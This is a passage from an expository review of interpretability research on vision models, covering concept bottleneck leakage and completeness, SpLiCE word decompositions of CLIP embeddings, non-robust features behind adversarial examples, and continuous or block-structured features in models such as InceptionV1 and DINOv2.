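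A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored 0.0017 for leakage, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. Its score was low because it predicts the category from the image rather than from its concepts.

### A score for completeness

Bottleneck models are new classifiers. To evaluate a list of concepts for an existing one, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, divide the classifier into two parts: the layers up to some point, and the remaining layers $h$. They reduce the activations at that point to a list of concept scores $v(x)$, train a small network $g$ to convert the scores back into activations, and pass the result to $h$. The completeness score is

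$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r},$$

where $f$ is now the whole original classifier, $y$ is the true category and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a classifier of 50 animals is right 90% of the time, and 79% of the time when it has to work from the concepts. Guessing gives 2%, so the completeness score is 0.77/0.88, or 0.875.

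Unlike an SAE's reconstruction error, this score depends only on activations that affect accuracy. It can also change abruptly. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer is the exclusive OR of many independent yes-or-no features, so changing any one reverses the answer. A list with 99 of 100 such features would score 0, and adding the last one would raise the score to 1.

The formula compares answers with the true category, not with the original model's answers. A list could therefore score 1 even if the answers based on it contain different mistakes from the original model's. The network $g$ can also pick up leaked information, because Yeh and colleagues use graded scores and a $g$ with 500 hidden neurons. They note that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people would suggest that the model relies on things that are hard to explain.

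### Rewriting CLIP's embeddings as words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, start with a vocabulary instead of learning a dictionary. It consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after some filtering. CLIP converts each of these into an embedding, the list of numbers that it uses to compare texts with images. If these embeddings are the columns of $C$, and $z$ is the embedding of an image, SpLiCE looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

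$$\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, so the method first subtracts the average from each. The penalty leaves between 5 and 20 words with a positive weight. For photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the main ones include "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For monarch butterflies they include "lilac flowers", and the team found purple flowers in nearly half of the photographs.

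*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that SpLiCE is mainly a way to interpret an embedding, not a classifier. To test what SpLiCE's words preserve, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings from them. CLIP classified images nearly as well from the rebuilt embeddings as from the originals. In a test on photographs of faces, accuracy at recognising gender was 98% with the original embeddings and 97% with the words, and accuracy at recognising glasses was 91% and 88%. Removing the words for glasses lowered accuracy for glasses to 69% and left gender at 96%, so the words carry some of the information that their meanings suggest.

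But the rebuilt embeddings did not closely match the originals in direction, and by that measure real words were often no better than random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is "non-semantic" noise, such as lighting and camera angle. This may be partly right, but it comes close to defining meaning as whatever short phrases can capture. On ImageNet, accuracy rose significantly when they added the category names to the vocabulary, because common words don't distinguish a red-breasted merganser from other ducks. The embeddings contained the information needed to tell them apart, and that information was clearly not noise.

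The method also assumes that embeddings combine linearly. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by putting two pictures on one blank page and approximating the page's embedding with a weighted sum of the pictures' separate embeddings. The best sum weighted the two pictures nearly equally, as expected, but on ImageNet its cosine with the page's embedding was only 0.76, which leaves about 42% of that embedding's squared length unaccounted for.

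### Predictive patterns that people can't see

A short list could also fail because some of what a model uses has no name. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these changes manipulate real patterns in the data that help to classify ordinary photographs, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

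For two categories, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive. A feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Non-robust features are useful but fail this test. To find out whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

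1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a wrong target category for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true category.
3. Change the image very slightly, so that the classifier's answer becomes the target.
4. Label the changed image with the target. To a person, the image looks the same as before and the label is simply wrong.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
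6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, a fixed rule sets the labels, so every dog might be labeled "frog". A network that learned from what people can see would label real dogs as frogs and get almost every photograph wrong. The new network instead classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and the patterns in those changes must also occur in ordinary photographs.

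These patterns make it hard to meet the condition that people understand the vocabulary's entries, since nobody can predict activations from a pattern they can't see. But "non-robust" refers only to how easily a small change disrupts a feature, so some of these patterns might turn out to be fine textures that people could describe if someone amplified them.

### Objections to the experiment

Gabriel Goh objected that the adversarial changes might add a little visible evidence for the target class. He found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy with random targets, but it can't explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible evidence points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are glitches. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge both points.

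Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the original result and found that ordinary attacks include both changes that manipulate patterns in the data and changes that exploit quirks of one network. To tell them apart, they compared the attacked network, a ResNet trained on small images, with four others that differed only in their random start. If a change also affected the others, it probably manipulated a pattern in the data. Otherwise, it exploited a quirk of the attacked network. Very weak attacks often exploited quirks, while stronger ones mostly manipulated patterns in the data.

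Another objection is that the patterns are useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from networks trained with category labels. They then trained on each set using four methods, three of which need no labels. On CIFAR-10, the robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images, while the non-robust features gave as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts and not really useful.

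That conclusion matters more for listing what is in photographs than for cataloguing one model, because the catalogue has to include the shortcuts the model uses. Models trained without labels might also have their own non-robust features, which Li and colleagues would have missed because they extracted features only from networks trained with labels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation of adversarial examples that would be compatible with a catalogue of named features. If features have overlapping directions, an attacker can activate many irrelevant ones slightly and let the interference add up. Suppose 400 features each have a cosine of 0.05 with the "frog" feature, and the attacker activates each at 0.05. Each adds only 0.0025 to "frog", but together they add 1. The change would look like noise even if every feature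 involved had a clear name.

In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made networks easier to attack, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. SAEs reconstructed activations better in adversarially trained networks. Less superposition would produce this result, but other changes in the network might too. If superposition explains adversarial vulnerability, it must also explain why a new network, which could arrange its features differently, learns anything from the old one's interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interference contains combinations of useful circuits, but they don't test this.

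No one seems to have published a repeat of the original experiment on current foundation models such as DINOv3 or SigLIP. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found faint directions in image data that help ordinary classifiers but robust ones can't use. This suggests that the patterns come partly from the data, so newer models could learn them too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarial training can improve how well CLIP judges the similarity of images. The paper's hypothesis is that this training suppresses non-robust features, which would mean that ordinary CLIP has them.

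### Doing the task and describing the model

Bottleneck models mainly show whether named concepts are enough to do a task. Such concepts seem to be enough for knee x-rays, and nearly enough for ImageNet if the leakage at five concepts is small. Whether an existing model does the task through those concepts is a separate question, and accuracy is poor evidence about it. The unrestricted ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the bottleneck that De Santis and colleagues built from it classifies 72.2% correctly. These figures guarantee only that the two models agree on at least 48.4% of photographs, because their other correct answers could be on different photographs.

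Taking the concepts from the original model's own activations makes the bottleneck more likely to match that model closely. But De Santis and colleagues trained new layers to predict the concepts and choose the category, and they acknowledge that the step from image to concept is still a black box. To show that the bottleneck describes the original model, they would need to compare the two on individual images, including ones the original gets wrong, and check that removing a concept has the same effect in both.

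Adversarial examples would be an especially demanding test of whether a concept bottleneck describes the original model. Suppose an invisible change to a photograph of a dog makes the original model classify it as a frog. If the bottleneck's concept scores stay the same, the bottleneck will still classify the photograph as a dog, so it doesn't describe how the original model reached "frog". If the scores do change and the bottleneck also classifies it as a frog, a concept such as "webbed feet" may now have a high score even though the photograph shows no webbed feet, in which case the concept's name is wrong for that photograph.

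## Features that form continuous ranges rather than separate items

A list of concepts has separate entries, but properties such as a wheel's size, position and angle to the camera vary continuously. When Goodfire plotted an image encoder's activations for pictures with a car in different places, the points formed a curve, with similar car positions at nearby points. Such a curve has no obvious places to divide it into separate entries.

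### How many entries a circle needs

The angle of a curve is a good test case, because it runs through 360 degrees and returns to its start. Let a detector's half-width $w$ be the distance from its preferred angle at which its activation falls to half its peak. If every angle has to activate some detector at half strength or more, neighbouring detectors can be at most $2w$ apart, so covering the circle takes

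$$N=\frac{360^\circ}{2w}$$

detectors, rounded up. Ten are enough if the half-width is 18 degrees, while a half-width of 5 degrees requires 36.

Covering the circle is not the same as describing it accurately. Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and a dictionary rebuilds each point from the one entry with the nearest direction. If that direction is off by $\delta$, the squared error is at least $\sin^2\delta$. With $N$ evenly spaced entries, $\delta$ can be as large as $180^\circ/N$. Keeping the squared error below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes

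$$N\ge\frac{180^\circ}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

| Largest squared error allowed | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 315 |

A finite list of features can approximate a continuous range to any chosen tolerance, but it can't cover the range exactly. Covering combinations of several ranges takes far more entries. With 32 steps each for angle, size, height and sideways position, a list of every combination has over a million entries. If the network represents the four properties separately, 128 entries are enough.

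The number of entries needed also depends on how many may be active at once. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, using no more than two at a time. But each direction is active across 240 degrees, so none of them means "curve at about 40 degrees".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the compact solution "capture" and the solution with many narrow entries "tiling". It found that SAEs trained on a language model mix the two. Rebuilding a range such as calendar years took many more entries than the range has dimensions. Some entries were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. The paper suggests that this partly explains why repeated extraction gives different dictionaries, since a range can be divided in many equally good ways. The argument should also apply to vision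 models, but these results don't test that.

### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features can't be divided into separate one-dimensional features. Their best-known example is the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. A circle takes two numbers to describe, but they count it as one feature. Roughly, several dimensions make one feature if no rotation of the axes splits them into either parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together.

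Points on a circle pass this test. If the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0, and if the first is 0, the second is 1 or −1, so the two aren't independent. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because a rotated circle is still a circle. But if brightness and size vary independently, the points fill a rectangle, and the two belong on the list separately. If a patch can show fur or glass but never both, the points form an L, so these also belong on the list separately.

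Properties of objects in photographs are rarely fully independent. Distant cars usually appear smaller and closer to the horizon, so a strict test would treat size and height in the picture as one feature. Applying the definition therefore requires another tolerance, for how much dependence to ignore.

### Curves, stripes and sunlight

There is good evidence that InceptionV1's curve detectors belong to one continuous family. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used 32 versions of each photograph: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their mirror images. A group crosscoder is a kind of SAE that receives a layer's activations for the original photograph but has to rebuild the activations for all 32 versions. Each entry consists of 32 blocks, one for each version, and rotating a feature means shifting its blocks. Two entries $f_i$ and $f_j$ are similar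 if some rotation or reflection $g$ makes them match:

$$S_{ij}=\max_g\,\cos\big(f_i,\,g(f_j)\big).$$

Detectors for curves at 0 and 90 degrees may have quite different directions, but shifting one by four places should make them match.

In module 3b, the entries formed clusters that mostly corresponded to the families in the hand-made catalogue, and the clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary SAE. The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. A curve entry matches itself only after a full turn, whereas a line entry also matches after half a turn. But Gorton had to choose rotations and reflections in advance, so the method couldn't have found other ranges, such as lighting conditions.

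Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, removed that restriction with a method called a block-sparse featurizer. It replaces each dictionary direction with a block of several directions, $D_g$, and rebuilds the activations as

$$\hat h=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g,$$

where one version of the method lets $S$ contain only the $k$ blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g\rVert$. The length of $z_g$ gives the strength of the feature, and its direction gives the version of the feature that is present.

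In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions was active for drawn curves at every angle. As a curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the block's variance followed a pattern that repeats once per turn, 18% a pattern that repeats twice, and 12% one that repeats three times. The second pattern is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated 180 degrees. The paper uses this to explain why some curve neurons also respond to the opposite angle.

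In DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, as measured by stable rank, even when they had 16 available. Stable rank is a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction, and it can be higher than the number of properties that vary in a feature. In the curve block, only the angle varies. But if each pattern splits evenly between two directions, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the variance, so the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4.

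On artificial data made of circles, spheres and similar shapes, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE. The researchers built this data to fit their method, so that result is unsurprising. The blocks also described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits at the same accuracy, which is more impressive. When the researchers moved a simulated sun around twelve 3D models, one block followed the brightness of the light on every model, and another followed the amount of shadow.

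Vision transformers also have graded detectors for the angle of stripes. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured how SAE features in several transformers responded to striped patterns at 36 angles. A feature's response typically fell to half its peak 15 to 40 degrees away from its preferred angle, about the same as for cells in the brain's primary visual cortex. Stripes look the same after a 180-degree turn, so three to six such detectors could cover every angle at half strength or more.

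In most of the models, stripes at similar angles produced similar activations in the early to middle layers, and this arrangement weakened later. DINOv2 and DINOv3 kept it until about 60% of the way through their layers, AIMv2 lost it after about 10%, and in MAE it was still getting stronger at the last layer. A linear formula could still recover the angle at every depth tested. So a layer can contain information about a continuous property without arranging its values in a neat circle, and a feature description written for one layer may not fit the next. The study used only artificial stripes, which are much simpler than the edges in photographs.

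### What 32,000 entries of DINOv2 contain

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, started from the usual assumption that features are separate directions. They trained an archetypal SAE, whose dictionary entries are averages of real activations, on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million images. The SAE has 32,000 entries, 8 of which are active per token, and explains more than 88% of the variance.

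They then asked which entries different tasks use. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ reads the activations, entry $i$ contributes on average

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(d_i\cdot w)$$

to its score. Classification drew on a wide range of entries. Segmentation, which labels the object at each patch, and depth estimation drew on smaller and mostly different sets. The 50 most important entries for segmentation were all active along the outlines of objects. To sort the entries for depth, the team altered images to remove particular cues, for instance by blurring away shadows. Three main groups emerged: entries for converging perspective lines, for shadows, and for changes between fine and coarse texture. Some entries responded to a mixture of these.

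For categories such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important entries for classification was also active almost everywhere except on the animal. The entry switched off when the team hid the animal, so it wasn't simply detecting background. For rabbits, it could be stated as "there is a rabbit in this image, but not on this patch". Someone naming this "Elsewhere" entry from a heat map would probably mislabel it "background". The importance formula may exaggerate its role, since an entry that is active on most of an image has a high average activation.

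Other findings fit poorly with a list of separate items. Three entries were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. In the early layers, a linear formula could identify a patch's exact location, but by the final layers the encoding of position had shrunk to a smooth two-dimensional sheet. Some entries came in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, which a catalogue could list more briefly as one scale. Within an image, activations changed smoothly from patch to patch even after the team removed the dimensions for position.

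### Mixtures of archetypes

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes a different picture to account for this. The model has groups of archetypes, or extreme examples, such as one group for animals and another for colours. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the contributions add up:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_j z_{ij}=1,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$ and $S$ contains the active groups.

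In an invented example with two neurons, the animal archetypes are rabbit (4, 0) and cat (0, 4), and the colour archetypes are brown (1, 1) and white (−1, 1). A patch that is three quarters rabbit, one quarter cat and halfway between brown and white has the activations (3, 1) + (0, 1) = (3, 2). Making it more like a rabbit necessarily makes it less like a cat, up to a limit of 100% rabbit. Under the usual assumption that features are directions, "rabbit" could grow without limit. If the archetype picture is right, strengthening a feature should stop helping once the activations reach the archetype.

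This picture creates a problem for stability, because different archetypes can produce the same set of possible activations. For example, adding (1, 0) to both animals and subtracting it from both colours changes every archetype but leaves the possible activations the same. Fel and colleagues show that activations from one layer generally don't determine the groups, even if we ignore shifts like this one. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

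Part of the argument for this proposal comes from attention. The weights in each attention head add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average, and the model adds up the outputs of its heads. The result is a sum of weighted averages, which is exactly the form proposed. But the items being averaged come from the patches of the current image, so they change from image to image. This structure therefore doesn't imply a fixed set of archetypes that a catalogue could list.

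The experiments are suggestive at best, and the paper calls them preliminary. Mixtures of only ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches about as accurately as the SAE did. But each set of archetypes had to fit only one image, while the SAE's dictionary had to fit all of them. The archetypes also tended to be active in clusters, as expected if they belong to groups.

In another test, the straight line between two tokens' activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. The path was nearly guaranteed to stay close, because it runs through real activations. The straight line's departure could count against the proposal. Sums of weighted averages from the same groups form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of its points should stay inside. The result is compatible with the proposal if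 the two tokens use different groups, but then the test provides little evidence about whether archetypes exist.

### Methods that find the shapes they assume

Researchers' methods partly determine whether they find directions, circles or archetypes. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what shape of concept each type of SAE can isolate. An entry in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose pale blue and vivid blue have the same direction but lengths of 1 and 3. An entry can be active for vivid blue alone or for both. But any boundary that includes pale blue and excludes vivid blue also includes activations near zero, which may have nothing to do with blue.

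A TopK SAE separates concepts by angle and uses the same number of entries for every input, so it works poorly when some concepts have many more dimensions than others. In a test with artificial concepts of 6 to 126 dimensions, it explained 80% of a concept's variance only when it used more entries than the concept had dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance between activations and stored points. On artificial clusters that no flat boundary could separate, the best SpaDE entry identified its cluster perfectly. The best entry in a standard SAE scored no more than 0.5 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. On DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet categories, SpaDE again had the most specific entries, with perfect scores for a few categories, such as tench and French horn.

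These tests don't show that each SAE finds only the shape it assumes. On DINOv2, all the SAE types largely separated the ten categories, and the researchers had designed the artificial data to break the older methods' assumptions. But a dictionary of straight directions is clearly poor evidence that the model's features are straight, since an SAE that assumes straight directions will return them whatever shape the features have. The same is true of dictionaries of blocks or archetypes.

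### Regions instead of directions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the basic unit should be a region of activation space. The invented car neuron, which computes $\max(0,\ \text{windows}+\text{wheels}-1)$, shows why direction alone isn't enough. If windows and wheels are both 0.4, the neuron's activation is 0. Doubling both to 0.8 leaves their direction unchanged but raises the neuron's activation to 0.6. The result also depends on which side of the boundary, windows + wheels = 1, the inputs lie.

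In a network whose neurons all set negative totals to zero, boundaries like this one divide the space into regions called polytopes. Within each region the same neurons are on, and the rest of the network acts as a single linear formula. This description is exact, but $M$ neurons can produce up to $2^M$ regions, or about a trillion for 40 neurons, so a full list would be finite but too long to be useful. Black and colleagues therefore treat a group of neighbouring regions as a feature, since neighbouring regions usually differ in only one neuron and process inputs in much the same way.

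"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" grouped similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and found that most groups had a single meaning, such as a particular kind of animal in InceptionV1's module 4c. Grouping also worked using only the record of which neurons were on, which identifies a region of activation space. However, directions extracted with non-negative matrix factorization also mostly had a single meaning, so regions didn't clearly outperform directions. Treating regions as features also has the problem of tolerance, because it requires deciding how similar two regions must be to count as the same feature.

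### Families with parameters

A catalogue can answer much of the geometric objection by listing families instead of single features. The ten curve neurons and the SAE entries for angles between theirs would become one entry, "curve at angle $\theta$". Each family's entry should specify when the feature is present, what its parameters are, and which activations go with each value. A reader could then predict the activations for a curve at 40 degrees without having seen an example. Turning a family into a predicate would require a range as well as a threshold, as in "there is a curve at an angle between 30 and 50 degrees".

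Parameters would also make rules of arrangement much shorter. Module 4c has 14 rows of positions. With a separate "windows" and "wheels" entry for each row, "windows above wheels" covers 91 different pairs of rows. With height as a parameter, it is one comparison:

$$\text{height}_{\text{windows}}>\text{height}_{\text{wheels}}.$$

A family can be defined broadly enough to cover anything. A single entry called "image", with thousands of parameters, would describe every activation without explaining any of them. The test for inseparable dimensions offers some protection, because it splits off parameters that vary independently. But even an entry with a readable name, such as "pretzel", is only half readable if people don't know what its parameters mean. In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues found a block for pretzels, and moving through it produced pretzels with different twists.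 When they laid grids over similar blocks for hats and coffee, the grids' axes had no clear meaning.

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so stability tests should compare whole blocks, as with the features that shared a plane.

The analysis of the InceptionV1 block is purely statistical, so it also remains to be shown that the model uses the curve features as a continuous family. A direct test would replace the block's contribution for a curve at one angle with its contribution for the same curve rotated by 40 degrees, leaving everything else unchanged. If later layers get the angle from the block, their circle and spiral detectors should respond much as they would to a photograph with the curve rotated.
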